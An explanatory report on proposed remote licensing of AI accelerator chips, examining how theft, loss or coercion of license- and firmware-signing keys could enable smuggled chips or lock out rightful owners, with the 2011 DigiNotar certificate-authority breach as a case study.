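# Stolen Keys and Malicious Lockout in Remotely Licensed AI Chips

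## How a remotely licensed chip works and which keys it relies on

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor specialized for the arithmetic that trains and runs large AI models. A remotely licensed accelerator would work only while it held a valid license, which is a digitally signed message that lets one particular chip do a stated amount of work. After doing that work, the chip would stop or slow to a small fraction of its speed until its owner obtained another license. A licensing authority, which could be a regulator, a company or a group of governments, would decide who gets licenses and sign them.

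No government appears to run a remote licensing scheme for AI chips. People have proposed such schemes as a way to enforce rules on chips after they are sold. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have been getting around the restrictions. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed building enforcement into the hardware. A security module on each chip would let it operate only with a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, so a smuggled chip would eventually stop working. Other writers want to use the same mechanism for treaties that would limit the training of the most capable AI models.

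As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out, these licenses are unrelated to export licenses, which are government permissions to ship a product. A chip license is a file that the chip reads.

Remote licensing is meant to let someone other than a chip's owner stop the chip. In practice, whoever holds a few secret keys has that power.

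### The cryptographic parts

A public-key signature scheme uses a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically related numbers. The holder of the private key keeps it secret and uses it to turn a message into a signature, a short piece of data that depends on every bit of the message. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature matches a message, but nobody can use the public key to make a new signature. A chip can therefore carry the licensing authority's public key openly and still reject a license made by the chip's owner. The check shows only that someone applied the private key to that exact message, not who did it or whether they had the right, so a forged license, meaning one signed with a stolen or misused key, also passes.

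Chipmakers already use signatures to control which firmware a chip runs. Firmware is the low-level software that runs first when a chip powers up and manages the hardware beneath everything the owner installs. The chipmaker signs each release, and at start-up the chip checks the signature before running the code, a process called secure boot. If the check fails, the chip does not start.

Firmware signatures do not expire, so an owner could reinstall an old release to exploit a security hole in it. To prevent this, the chip can store a rollback counter, a number that can only increase, and reject any release whose version number is below it. One way to build the counter is to burn microscopic fuses in sequence, one for each step, since a burned fuse is hard to restore.

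Old licenses pose the same problem, because an owner could give the chip a license it has already used up. A counter can prevent that too, as can a nonce, a fresh random number that ties a license to one request. The chip generates the number, the authority signs a license that includes it, and the chip accepts only a license with that number.

The authority would normally keep its private key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs with the key without letting anyone copy it out. The module does much less to prevent misuse of the key. An intruder who controls the computer that sends requests to the module can get signatures for as long as the access lasts, without ever seeing the key. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a similar component inside chips has the same weakness, because nobody can rely on its output if its input is corrupt, even when it processes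 that input correctly.

### A license enforced by firmware

James Petrie, who co-wrote the O'Gara report, has published two designs that combine these parts. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the earlier one, which he wanted a chipmaker to be able to deliver within a year, ideally as a firmware update to chips already in use.

The license is a small file containing an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work), the ID of the chip it is for, and its own ID number. Petrie's example grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running continuously at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use up in a little under eight days.

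Petrie's design meters clock cycles because it aims only to switch chips on or off, without judging what they compute, and cycles closely track time in use. Every chip can count them. Many chips probably also have more than one clock, so the firmware could compare readings and catch an owner who had tampered with one. Designers could instead meter energy, memory traffic or arithmetic operations, and O'Gara and colleagues list several candidates.

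After secure boot, the firmware looks in the chip's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a license that passes four checks:

1. The device ID in the license matches the ID of this chip.
2. The license ID is higher than that of any license the chip has used before.
3. The allowance is a reasonable number (a negative one, for instance, fails).
4. The signature fits the contents of the license and the public key of the licensing authority, a copy of which sits inside the firmware.

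The device ID prevents a license from unlocking other chips, and the rising license ID prevents the owner from using it twice. If no license passes, the chip reports that it has none and does no computation. If one passes, the chip stores the license ID as used, then adds the allowance to its meter, and is then ready for work. If the chip added the allowance first, an owner could cut the power before the ID was stored and use the license again. *WADJET* (2026), a design for a gate that passes only authorized jobs to accelerators on reprogrammable chips, explicitly requires the same order.

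The meter then counts down with the clock. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license, starting again with the four checks.

An owner can store several licenses, called reserve licenses, so that the chip moves from one to the next without a pause. The number of licenses the authority hands out determines how long chips would keep running if it stopped issuing them. Petrie sees the reserve mainly as a weakness, because an owner who has hoarded licenses can keep running chips after the authority wants the work to end. He proposes attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its own state. Before granting more licenses, the authority would ask for this kind of proof that the chip had used its old ones.

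When the chip switches off, it loses whatever remains of a partly used license, because saving the balance would require memory that the chip can rewrite and the owner cannot. Even the list of used licenses needs protected memory, which may be scarce. Petrie suggests using spare fuses and guesses that a chip has tens or perhaps hundreds of unused bits. If a chip had 100 and each license burned one, a five-year life would allow one license every 18 days, and each license would have to carry more than twice the allowance in his example. A chip that the authority wanted to stop could then run for up to 18 more days, so the number of spare fuses limits how fast the off-switch can work.

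Old firmware is the other obvious way to avoid the license check, since releases from before the licensing scheme don't contain one and still carry valid signatures. Every chip therefore needs its rollback counter raised past those releases. The maker can do this in the factory for new chips, but for chips already sold it depends on the owner installing an update, which Petrie would encourage through regulation or by making it a condition of warranties and future purchases.

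All of this is in one piece of firmware, with one meter and one place where the decision to halt is made. Petrie concedes that someone with physical access to the chip could attack the hardware directly. He expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat across thousands of chips. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a licensed chip because none exist.

### Thousands of switches in the silicon

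*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) addresses that weakness by replacing the single point of control with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block does a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right, and does so only while it has an allowance.

When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero. Each block generates a 128-bit nonce with its own random number generator. The chip collects the nonces and sends them out, most likely to the owner, who forwards them to the licensing authority. The authority signs a license for each nonce and sends the licenses back. Each block then checks the signature on its license using a public key the manufacturer wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance by a set amount. Each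 operation the block performs lowers the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its piece of logic.

A few stopped blocks are enough to spoil the chip's results, because the calculations pass through all of them. An attacker would therefore have to defeat most of the blocks, without damaging the working circuits packed around them. Petrie notes that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once.

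The added circuits seem to need little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, at four transistors each, and Petrie rounds the total for a block to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion, and Petrie assumes they would take up roughly the same share of the chip's area. The random number generator adds almost nothing, since a published design needs only 70 transistors. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one the authority has already signed at around 10<sup>-25</sup>, assuming 36 trillion earlier licenses. (The inputs he lists, including 1,000 blocks per chip, multiply to 3.65 trillion; his total requires 10,000 blocks. The chance is negligible either way.) He worries more that thousands of extra circuits could complicate the physical layout, that a flaw in the blocks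 could stop legitimate work, and that the scheme needs the cooperation of the leading chip designers.

Both designs halt by default because an authority cannot count on delivering an "off" command to a chip, which may be in an unknown place, in a shielded room, with no internet connection. If the chip needs permission to continue, hiding it only cuts off its supply of licenses. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, after the train handle that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. The same property exposes rightful owners to lockout, in which their chips stop because no valid license reaches them. A lockout can happen when the authority withholds a license, someone cuts a cable, or a signing server burns down.

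The two designs differ in whether licenses can be signed in advance. License IDs in the 2024 design count upward, so an authority can sign next month's licenses today and the owner can store them. The other design uses a random nonce, so the authority cannot sign a license until the block has generated that number. A large allowance would keep a running chip going for days, but any restart would reset the allowance to zero, and the chip would need a new license from the authority immediately.

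Petrie also sketches a block without a random number generator, mainly because random numbers are hard to audit. Its nonce consists of the block's ID and a license counter, and about 2,000 bits of permanent memory would cover daily licenses for five years. Because these nonces are predictable, an authority could sign licenses for such blocks in advance and give owners a reserve that survives a restart, although Petrie does not propose the variant for that purpose.

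### Two signing keys and their holders

The license-signing key is the licensing authority's private key, and anyone who has it can make licenses that chips accept. In his 2024 paper, Petrie did not settle who should hold it, but thought it should probably not be the chipmaker, which has a conflict of interest because turning customers down is bad publicity. He would let the chipmaker distribute the signed licenses from its existing servers, so that the regulator would not have to run much infrastructure. For air-gapped chips, which have no connection to outside networks, the owner could collect device IDs and email them in. The 2025 paper mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as possible holders. CNAS was content for either the manufacturer or a regulator to hold the key.

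*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents that borrows the licensing idea, argues that the central choice is who holds the license-signing key, because the holder is in effect the governing authority. Its candidates are a regulator, an escrow agent, and a group of stakeholder representatives using a threshold signature, which requires at least *k* of *n* key holders to sign. Petrie suggested a similar threshold scheme in 2024, in which perhaps two-thirds of a set of approved regulators would sign each license.

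The firmware-signing key belongs to the chipmaker. Unlike the license-signing key, it already exists, because makers of advanced chips sign their firmware, and it will remain whether or not any government adopts licensing.

In the 2024 design, the chipmaker's firmware-signing key is also more powerful than the authority's key. The firmware contains the authority's public key, and the chipmaker's signature protects it from alteration. Anyone who can sign firmware can therefore issue a version with a different public key or no meter. Even a regulator that guarded its own key perfectly would still depend on a private company to protect the firmware-signing key.

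The 2025 design removes that dependence, since the public key is part of the circuit and no firmware update can change it. Firmware might still carry nonces and licenses to and from the blocks, so bad firmware could stop licenses from reaching them, but it could not authorize them to work. But an authority that needed to move to a new key would have to wait for new chips, unless the manufacturer had wired in spare public keys from the start.

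### What exists as of November 2026

Several of the parts a remotely licensed chip needs are in commercial use. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, quoted by Petrie, describes a companion device that authenticates the firmware before the processor can start, with rollback protection and a way to revoke keys. Petrie infers that the H100 has every feature his 2024 design strictly needs, though he could not tell how much protected memory is left for recording used licenses. Current accelerators also have performance counters that track operations and memory traffic, but O'Gara and colleagues explain that these would not work as license meters because the user can reset them.

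The closest commercial precedent for remotely licensed AI chips is Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain features of Intel's chips. It stops ordinary customers from using features they haven't paid for, but AI chip licensing would face well-funded attackers who have physical access to the hardware. CNAS warned that commercial security features of this general kind are not usually built to withstand such attackers.

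Neither of Petrie's designs seems to have reached a working chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated twenty governance mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rated hardware off-switches and on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. It rated requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically as "speculative". These ratings rest on published documents, so they would not reflect unannounced work inside a chip company.

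*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, implemented an authenticated off-switch for two GPU designs and verified it as a circuit description, without manufacturing a chip. An undated newsletter post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, reports that in November 2024 developers demonstrated an early prototype of a related device, a guard processor that enforces rules on the accelerator it accompanies. The post adds that the device was not ready for deployment and that no project was then active. If the post is right, the claim that there are no prototypes is a little too strong for the wider field, but the guard processor does not bring a licensed chip much closer.

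*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three include firmware-based offline licensing and four include kill switches, which let an outsider disable a chip remotely. Only one includes both. Enforcement still relies on the law. When the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November 2026 to keep "foreign actors" from using advanced American computing technology, Nvidia warned its customers about the risk of a lawsuit (Morales, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, November 17, 2026).

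Petrie guessed that building remote licensing in firmware would take three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, but cautioned that the details of the chips are not public. About two years later, nobody has announced either, apparently because only chipmakers can sign firmware for their chips and none has publicly taken on the work. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardened hardware version, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the new chips are in service. On those figures, if a chipmaker started in November 2026, licensed chips would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034.

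## What theft, loss or coercion of each key would do

An institution can lose proper control of a key in four ways. A thief can copy it. A fire, saboteur or clerical mistake can destroy it. Someone can force its holder to sign or to stop signing. New leaders can take over the institution and use the key for their own ends while still following the official signing procedure.

A licensed chip regularly needs a new signature to keep working. A thief who can make signatures can keep chips running without the licensor's approval. If the key is destroyed or its holder refuses to sign, the chips are locked out. Someone who controls the firmware-signing key could cause either outcome, because the firmware contains the license check. A new license or new firmware would end some lockouts, but others would brick the chips, so that only physical repair or replacement could restore service.

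The table gives the likely results for both of Petrie's designs. Its last row covers the private key that each chip uses for attestation.

| Key | Thief copies it | Someone destroys it | Holder acts under coercion | Institution falls into other hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License-signing key, 2024 design (public key in firmware) | Chips run on forged licenses; a thief can also block chips | Lockout once stored licenses run out; new firmware can end it | Licenses for chips that should stop, or none for chosen owners | The same, disguised as ordinary decisions |
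| License-signing key, 2025 design (public key in silicon) | Chips run on forged licenses for the rest of their lives | Bricking once current allowances run out | The same, but harder to aim at one owner | The same, disguised as ordinary decisions |
| Firmware-signing key | Firmware with no license check, or firmware that stops the chip | Chips keep running, but nobody can repair their firmware | One harmful release with a genuine signature | Unwanted changes inside routine updates |
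| Chip's own private key | False reports of location or license use | The chip cannot prove its state and may get no licenses | The chipmaker disowns genuine chips | The same, over a longer period |

### The license-signing key

Someone who copies the license-signing key can make a license for any chip whose ID they know, and owners can read the IDs of their own chips. A thief who kept the theft secret could run smuggled chips for years without the authority noticing, because forged licenses never pass through its servers. If the thief published the key, any owner could license their own chips without the authority's approval.

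If the key is destroyed, chips keep running until they have used up their allowances and reserve licenses, then stop. In the 2025 design, the matching public key is part of the circuit and nobody can reconstruct the private key, so Petrie concludes that the chips would never work again. In the 2024 design, the chipmaker could sign new firmware containing a new public key, which a locked chip should be able to load because the firmware starts before the license check. The lockout would last until the chipmaker wrote the firmware and owners installed it.

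A coerced holder can cause either result and can choose the victim. Each license in the 2024 design names one chip, so whoever controls the holder could withhold licenses from one company's chips and leave everyone else's running. The random nonces in the 2025 design carry no chip ID, so the authority could single out an owner only by who sent the request. The owner might get around that by sending its nonces through a friendly licensee.

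Refusals are also hard to police because they produce no signature. A transparency log, which is a public, append-only record of everything an authority has signed, would expose an improper license if the authority had to log each one, but it would not record a refusal. This also makes a captured institution hard to catch, since no key has leaked and every license it does issue is genuine.

### The firmware-signing key and the chip's own key

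The chipmaker's key needs equal protection, and an attacker might not have to steal it. In his 2024 paper, Petrie also considered a chipmaker employee who introduces a backdoor or creates modified firmware.

With this key, freeing a chip is easier than locking one, because an owner who wants to escape licensing will willingly install the modified firmware. To lock someone else's chips, an attacker must get the firmware onto them through the chipmaker's update service or a break-in at the data center. That attacker could then do more damage than one who withheld licenses. Malicious firmware could stop a chip from computing and also raise its rollback counter to the limit, so that the chip rejected every genuine release afterwards. Petrie does not describe this attack, but it follows from the fact that the counter can only rise.

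If the chipmaker lost its key, no chips would stop immediately, because a chip needs only the public key to check the firmware it already has. But the chipmaker could no longer fix security holes or, in the 2024 design, replace the authority's public key. Losing the authority's key as well would therefore permanently disable chips that could have survived the loss of either key alone.

A flawed release can do some of the same harm as a theft. An owner who finds a security hole in a signed version can exploit it indefinitely by never updating. Petrie proposes testing each release thoroughly and, if someone finds a hole, telling owners to update and raise the counter.

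The chip's own key matters less, since a thief has to extract it from each chip separately. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call its protection the main security issue for remote location checks, because anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. An owner who extracted it could presumably also hoard licenses by faking proof that the chip had used its old ones. Destroying or altering the chipmaker's list of the matching public keys would do more damage, because an authority that insisted on proof before issuing licenses would have to turn away every chip at once.

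### Petrie's countermeasures

A table in the 2025 paper lists three threats to the system around the chips: deletion of the authority's keys, theft of those keys, and loss of the network connection.

Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, certified hardware security modules and strict physical access controls to protect keys from deletion. To protect them from theft, he recommends the same modules and access controls, a quorum so that no party can sign alone, and different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key unlocks only one batch.

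Some of these measures conflict. Backups protect against loss but create more copies to steal. Requiring more signers for a quorum makes theft harder, but fewer lost keys or refusals can then prevent signing. Batch keys limit the damage from both theft and destruction, provided the authority stores them apart.

His advice to mix several kinds of security block has a similar drawback. Some blocks would use other signature algorithms, and some would hold a secret shared with the authority, in case quantum computers break the usual public-key methods. A thief would need several keys to run such a chip, because a few stopped blocks of any kind would spoil its results. For the same reason, losing any one key would lock the chip. The authority would also need a database of the shared secrets, which it would have to keep secret and intact. With 1,000 such blocks on each of a million chips, and a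 256-bit secret in each block, the database would be 32 gigabytes.

Petrie would guard against a network failure by issuing licenses that last for days and planning other ways to carry nonces and licenses, including satellite links and storage devices carried by courier. A 16-byte nonce from each of 10,000 blocks makes 160 kilobytes per chip, so one portable drive could hold the requests from 100,000 chips. But the chips would have to stay switched on until the courier returned, because a restart would replace the nonces and make the new licenses useless.

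The table omits coercion and capture because Petrie's paper does not cover how authorization decisions are made. Both attackers he describes, a nation-state and a clandestine project with a budget of about $1 billion, want to unlock chips. He lists preventing the misuse of security blocks against legitimate users as a security goal, but the only party in his threat model who tries to cause a lockout is whoever deletes the keys. The table is therefore more useful to an authority concerned about smuggling than to a chip owner concerned that the authority might lock their chips.

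### A forged license that blocks genuine ones

Petrie's papers do not present the next three failures as threats. They are inferences from the rules of his designs.

A stolen license-signing key can lock chips out as well as unlock them, because the 2024 design requires each new license to have a higher ID than the last. Suppose a chip has just used license 40, and someone with the stolen key gives it a forged license numbered 4,000,000,000. The signature is valid and the number is higher, so the chip accepts the license and stores the number. When the forged license's allowance runs out, the authority sends license 41, but the chip rejects it as old, along with every other genuine license in the sequence.

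The attacker would need the ID of each target chip and a way to deliver the license, perhaps through the servers that distribute genuine ones. An accident could have the same effect, for instance if a database error at the authority added a few zeros to the next license ID.

Software engineers know this as a fast-forward attack. The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification, begun in 2009, for software-update systems that must withstand the theft of some of their keys. The *Security* page of its website describes an attacker who raises version numbers far above their current value, so that the updating software treats every later genuine update as an attempt to reinstall an old one. If there is a maximum number and the attacker uses it, no later update can get through.

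TUF's remedy is for the holders of its offline root keys to replace the online keys that sign everyday version information. When a user's computer detects the change, it deletes the stored files that contain the inflated version numbers and starts again with files signed by the new keys.

A chip cannot simply copy TUF's approach of deleting ordinary files, because nobody should be able to erase the chip's record of used licenses. If that record consists of burned fuses, as Petrie suggested, a forged license that pushed the counter to its maximum would burn all the fuses and brick the chip.

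The authority could adapt the remedy by skipping ahead to a still higher ID, if it knew the number stored in the chip and the forger had not used the maximum. Alternatively, the chip could keep a separate count for each public key, so that firmware with a new key ignored the old count. On a chip with only 100 spare fuses, however, reserving half for a replacement key would double the interval between licenses to 36 days, so an unwanted chip could keep running for twice as long.

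Limiting how far the license number can jump might be cheaper. TUF accepts a new root file only if its version number is exactly one higher than the last. A chip could allow jumps of up to, say, ten, so that an owner who lost a license could still use the next. An attacker would then need hundreds of millions of forged licenses to use up a 32-bit number range, but only ten to burn 100 fuses.

The main 2025 design avoids the problem by using random nonces. The variant that counts licenses instead is more exposed. Nobody can make its count jump, but someone with a stolen key could feed about 2,000 valid licenses to a block in quick succession and use up the memory meant to last five years.

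### A power cut during an outage

Petrie advises issuing licenses that last for days, but these protect a chip only while it stays on, because a restart wipes the allowance in the 2025 design. If the authority is offline, a power failure locks even a chip with four days of allowance left.

A crash, routine maintenance or a firmware update that needs a restart would do the same. While the authority is offline, an operator could therefore be unable to install an urgent security fix without stopping its own chips. An attacker who could take the authority offline and cut the power to a data center could stop the chips there without waiting for their allowances to run out.

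Some defenses against tampering add to the risk of lockout. Petrie suggests circuits that reset the allowance when they detect a voltage glitch, which attackers can use to make a chip skip its security checks. A false alarm would usually be a small inconvenience, but during an outage it would cause a lockout. Under a similar rule in his 2024 design, a chip discards the rest of its license if its usage meters disagree.

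The 2024 design copes better overall because a chip that restarts can use the next license in its reserve. The loophole that worried Petrie would keep honest owners' chips running. His fallback version for chips without suitable memory lacks this protection, because those chips would ask for a new license each time they start.

### A public key that nobody can replace

The usual remedy for a stolen key is revocation, which means telling devices to stop trusting it. The 2025 design cannot do this because the public key is part of the circuit, so licenses made with the stolen key would keep working until the chips wore out. Petrie prefers building the key into the circuit because nobody can then misconfigure it after the chip leaves the factory.

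Wiring spare public keys into each chip would protect against lockout if the authority accidentally destroyed its main private key, because it could use a spare, but it would not protect against theft. Each chip would still accept the stolen key unless someone delivered an order to stop, and an owner who was using forged licenses would block the order. If one signature were enough to license a chip, every spare would also be another key worth stealing.

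A public key stored in firmware is easier to change because the chipmaker can issue a release with a new one. Honest owners will install that release, but owners with forged licenses will keep the old one, which their chips will still accept.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a security processor that enforces rules agreed among states. In the basic version, the processor accepts a new firmware release only if every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, has signed it. Each release expires, perhaps after three months, and a device without a newer one locks down. If the license-signing key were stolen, the approvers could put a new public key in the next release, and forged licenses would stop working within three months. But if the approvers could not agree on the next release, every device would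 lock down when its current release expired.

### Sharing the power to stop chips

Because licenses expire, each approver could refuse to sign until the others made concessions. Aarne and Petrie see particular danger in an approver that has found a way around the rules on its own chips, because it could withhold its signature and disable everyone else's chips.

Their remedy is to let some fraction of the approvers, perhaps only one, extend the current release. A state could then cheat by publicly signing a stricter release while secretly extending the old one for some of its own data centers. Requiring a majority to extend makes this harder, but if there are three blocs, two of them could then extort the third by refusing to extend its release. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers whatever it signs and cannot issue conflicting releases, though they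 leave the details to further research.

One proposal for licenses that switch on individual chips is to accept a signature from any one of several major states. This is a strong defense against lockout through a coerced, captured or destroyed key, since chips would be disabled only if every state refused to sign or lost its key. It is weak against theft, because a thief needs only the least protected key to issue licenses.

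The rule also defeats much of the purpose of licensing. The United States could not use licensing to enforce export controls against China if China held one of the keys, and any state in the group could keep its own developers' chips running after the other states wanted them to stop. Licensing would still work against chips that every major government wanted shut off, such as those stolen by a criminal group.

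Aarne and Petrie suggest other safeguards, including a minimum of computing that no rule could forbid, such as work on small clusters or with models already approved as safe. They admit that this would be very hard to build into early versions. A simpler option is an agreement in which the security processors only prove what chips have done. States would punish violations by other means, and no key could stop a chip. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably also be more stable.

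They argue that governments would adopt anything like this only if they thought AI might be as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they would impose some form of oversight anyway. That is a good argument for the version that only provides proof, but it is less convincing for off-switches, because ordinary inspections and reporting rules, however intrusive, cannot shut down a country's data centers in days.

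Ansari considers politics the main obstacle to remote disablement. Concentrating the authority would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would find unacceptable, and a few chip-producing countries, chiefly the United States, would hold that power. Ansari also points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters of such schemes often cite as a model, works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off their nuclear facilities.

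Licensing would add a lot to the leverage the United States already has over chip buyers through export controls. An export ban withholds chips that a country has not yet received, while refusing a license would stop the ones it already depends on.

It is less clear whether states would reject the arrangement. Ansari's evidence is mainly earlier writing about countries' fears of "AI protectionism" and American dominance. A country that cannot otherwise buy advanced chips might prefer licensed ones to none, and Petrie suggested in 2024 that chipmakers might adopt licensing to sell to such customers. Those buyers would also have a strong reason to develop chips without a switch. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation.

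Sharing the authority among several states would weaken the objection, but Ansari found only concepts for this, not detailed designs. One open question is what should happen when a required signatory does not respond. If the system treated silence as refusal, a cyberattack on one government's signing office could stop chips everywhere. If it treated silence as consent, an attacker could get approval by blocking that office's communications. Countries outside the group would still depend on the goodwill of its members.

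If several countries shared the license-signing key, the chipmaker would still hold the firmware-signing key. In the 2024 design, a government able to compel the chipmaker could therefore free chips from licensing or stop them from working, no matter how many countries had to approve a license. In Aarne and Petrie's design, the approvers would control the security processor's firmware, but the accelerator beside it would presumably still run only firmware signed by its maker. For most advanced AI chips, that maker is an American company.

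## DigiNotar, 2011: a certificate authority is broken into and trust is withdrawn

No licensing authority exists yet, so no license-signing key has been stolen. Certificate authorities, which vouch for websites with digital signatures, hold similar keys and have sometimes lost control of them. The Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar went bankrupt in 2011, about three weeks after the public learned of a break-in.

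When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the website presents a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to that site's domain name. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of certificate authorities' public root keys. An authority rarely uses its private root key, which authorizes the issuing keys that sign websites' certificates. The browser accepts a certificate if a chain of signatures leads back to a root key on its list.

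Any certificate authority that a browser trusted could vouch for any site, so a Gmail user's safety in 2011 depended on companies that Google had never dealt with. A chip that accepted licenses from any one of several states would have the same weakness.

### The break-in

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries and by 2011 belonged to VASCO, an American security company. It sold website certificates under its own brand, personal certificates with the legal force of a handwritten signature, and certificates for Dutch public services under a state program called PKIoverheid. According to *Black Tulip*, the final report of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on June 17, 2011 and reached the protected part of its network on July 1. The intruder made the first forged certificate on July 10.

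DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module in a guarded room, but the intruder did not need to copy them to use them. Staff activated each key with a smartcard, and an active key would sign what DigiNotar's servers sent to the module. DigiNotar had almost no record of when staff had used the cards. However, its servers had been automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, which requires an active key. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder had a potential opportunity to use the keys that signed those lists.

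The card for the payment-terminal certificates had reportedly stayed in a vault, and ministers continued to treat those certificates as sound. A licensing authority could protect its root key in the same way, but not its issuing key, which must always be ready to sign if chips need a new license every few days.

Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates. Its interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), listed the names on them, including Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA and the Israeli and British foreign intelligence services. Prins also reported that the signing servers in the guarded room all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak password gave access to all of them, and that the public web servers ran outdated software.

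The total of 531 is a minimum. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted or altered some of the records, so investigators could not rule out other forgeries. The signing software could also have produced a forgery with the same serial number and dates as a genuine certificate. Since nobody could tell genuine certificates from forged ones, the industry's rules required DigiNotar to revoke everything its affected authorities had issued.

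A licensing authority that lost its records in this way would face the same problem. It could not cancel only the forged licenses, because it would have no reliable list of the genuine ones. It would have to give up the key, and every chip that depended on it would need a new key.

### Forty-one days

DigiNotar discovered the forgeries on July 19, when staff repaired an automatic test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its office records. (The cabinet at first dated the discovery to June 19, but Fox-IT's final report puts it a month later.) According to Prins, the company revoked 128 certificates that day, 129 on July 21 and 75 on July 27. It hired a security firm and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem, but about 200 of the forgeries Fox-IT later counted were still valid.

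One of the fraudulent certificates covered every address ending in google.com. From August 4 someone used it on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran, probably by corrupting the directories that translate website names into network addresses. Victims' browsers showed a normal secure connection to the fake site. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 network addresses that had checked the certificate with DigiNotar, 95% of them Iranian. They considered this a very rough measure of the number of victims, since several people can share one address and some old browsers never made the check. The attacker could probably read victims' email and use it to reset their passwords on other services.

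The attack ended because Google had built into Chrome an extra check on certificates for its own sites. On August 28, a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google help forum. Germany's government computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which called DigiNotar on August 29. DigiNotar, which had known of the break-in for 41 days, revoked the certificate that evening.

DigiNotar had not told the government about the break-in. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, complained in *Operation Black Tulip* that the company had not told its customers either. DigiNotar had revoked the forged certificates it could find, but Google and the browser makers could have blocked the others if they had known to look for them.

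Chrome's warning reached someone the forgery harmed, who had reason to complain. Most forged licenses would have no such victim, because the owner of a smuggled chip would want the license. The licensing authority would have to find the forged licenses itself, and a test like DigiNotar's would miss any made with a copied key. It could compare the license IDs that chips report having used with the IDs it issued, but this would find forgeries only on chips whose owners still submit reports.

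### A government that could not switch off its own certificates

DigiNotar at first told the Dutch government that only its own-brand certificates were affected, but on September 2 Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out forged government certificates.

When an authority's certificates may have been forged, the safe response is to reject all of them. But the trade magazine CIO reported that DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands, and many of them connected computers with no person present to click past a warning. In a letter to parliament of September 5, published in the lower house's information technology file, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), the cabinet explained that switching off all the certificates at once could have cut automated links between networks and interrupted the work that relied on them.

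Ministers withdrew trust in DigiNotar anyway, at a press conference on the night of September 2 to 3, but kept its systems running. With VASCO's agreement, the state took over operations so that it could revoke the certificates in stages. The Dutch justice inspectorate's review of the crisis (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*) gives a second motive for withdrawing trust publicly. Several companies issued PKIoverheid certificates under the Dutch state's own root key, and officials feared that browser makers would reject all of these certificates. They hoped that publicly withdrawing trust in DigiNotar would protect the other companies.

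The timing depended on Microsoft, which planned an update for Tuesday, September 6 that would make Windows reject every DigiNotar certificate. Government officials debated what to say about it. If they called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, the government would lose the public's trust, but calling them unsafe might cause the disruption officials wanted to avoid. They asked Microsoft to delay the update.

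Microsoft was reluctant to delay the update because its users would be protected later than its competitors' users. On Monday morning it agreed to a week's delay for the Netherlands. Forstrom (2011) announced this in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* as a response to the government's "explicit request". Microsoft then refused to issue a joint press release, in case a state appeared to be directing its security decisions. From September 6, Dutch users could choose to install the update, and Microsoft installed it automatically on September 13.

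The extra week helped. The national login system, DigiD, had new certificates by the afternoon of September 6. The vehicle registry's task was harder because the police, insurers and everyone else connected to it had to switch at the same time. Seven teams of specialists helped municipalities. Lawyers still had about 13,000 certificates to replace, and the bar association went back to exchanging paper with the courts. Notaries, bailiffs and the land registry agreed on a workaround, and the government told the Tweede Kamer that it was justifiable in a closed and controlled setting.

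The update caused only limited disruption, mainly at some municipalities' online service desks, according to a second cabinet letter to the Tweede Kamer, dated September 16. Some organizations had blocked the update manually to gain more time. DigiNotar's government certificates stayed valid until September 28 and most of the others until November 1, 59 days after ministers declared them untrustworthy. The tax service kept some longer, with extra precautions.

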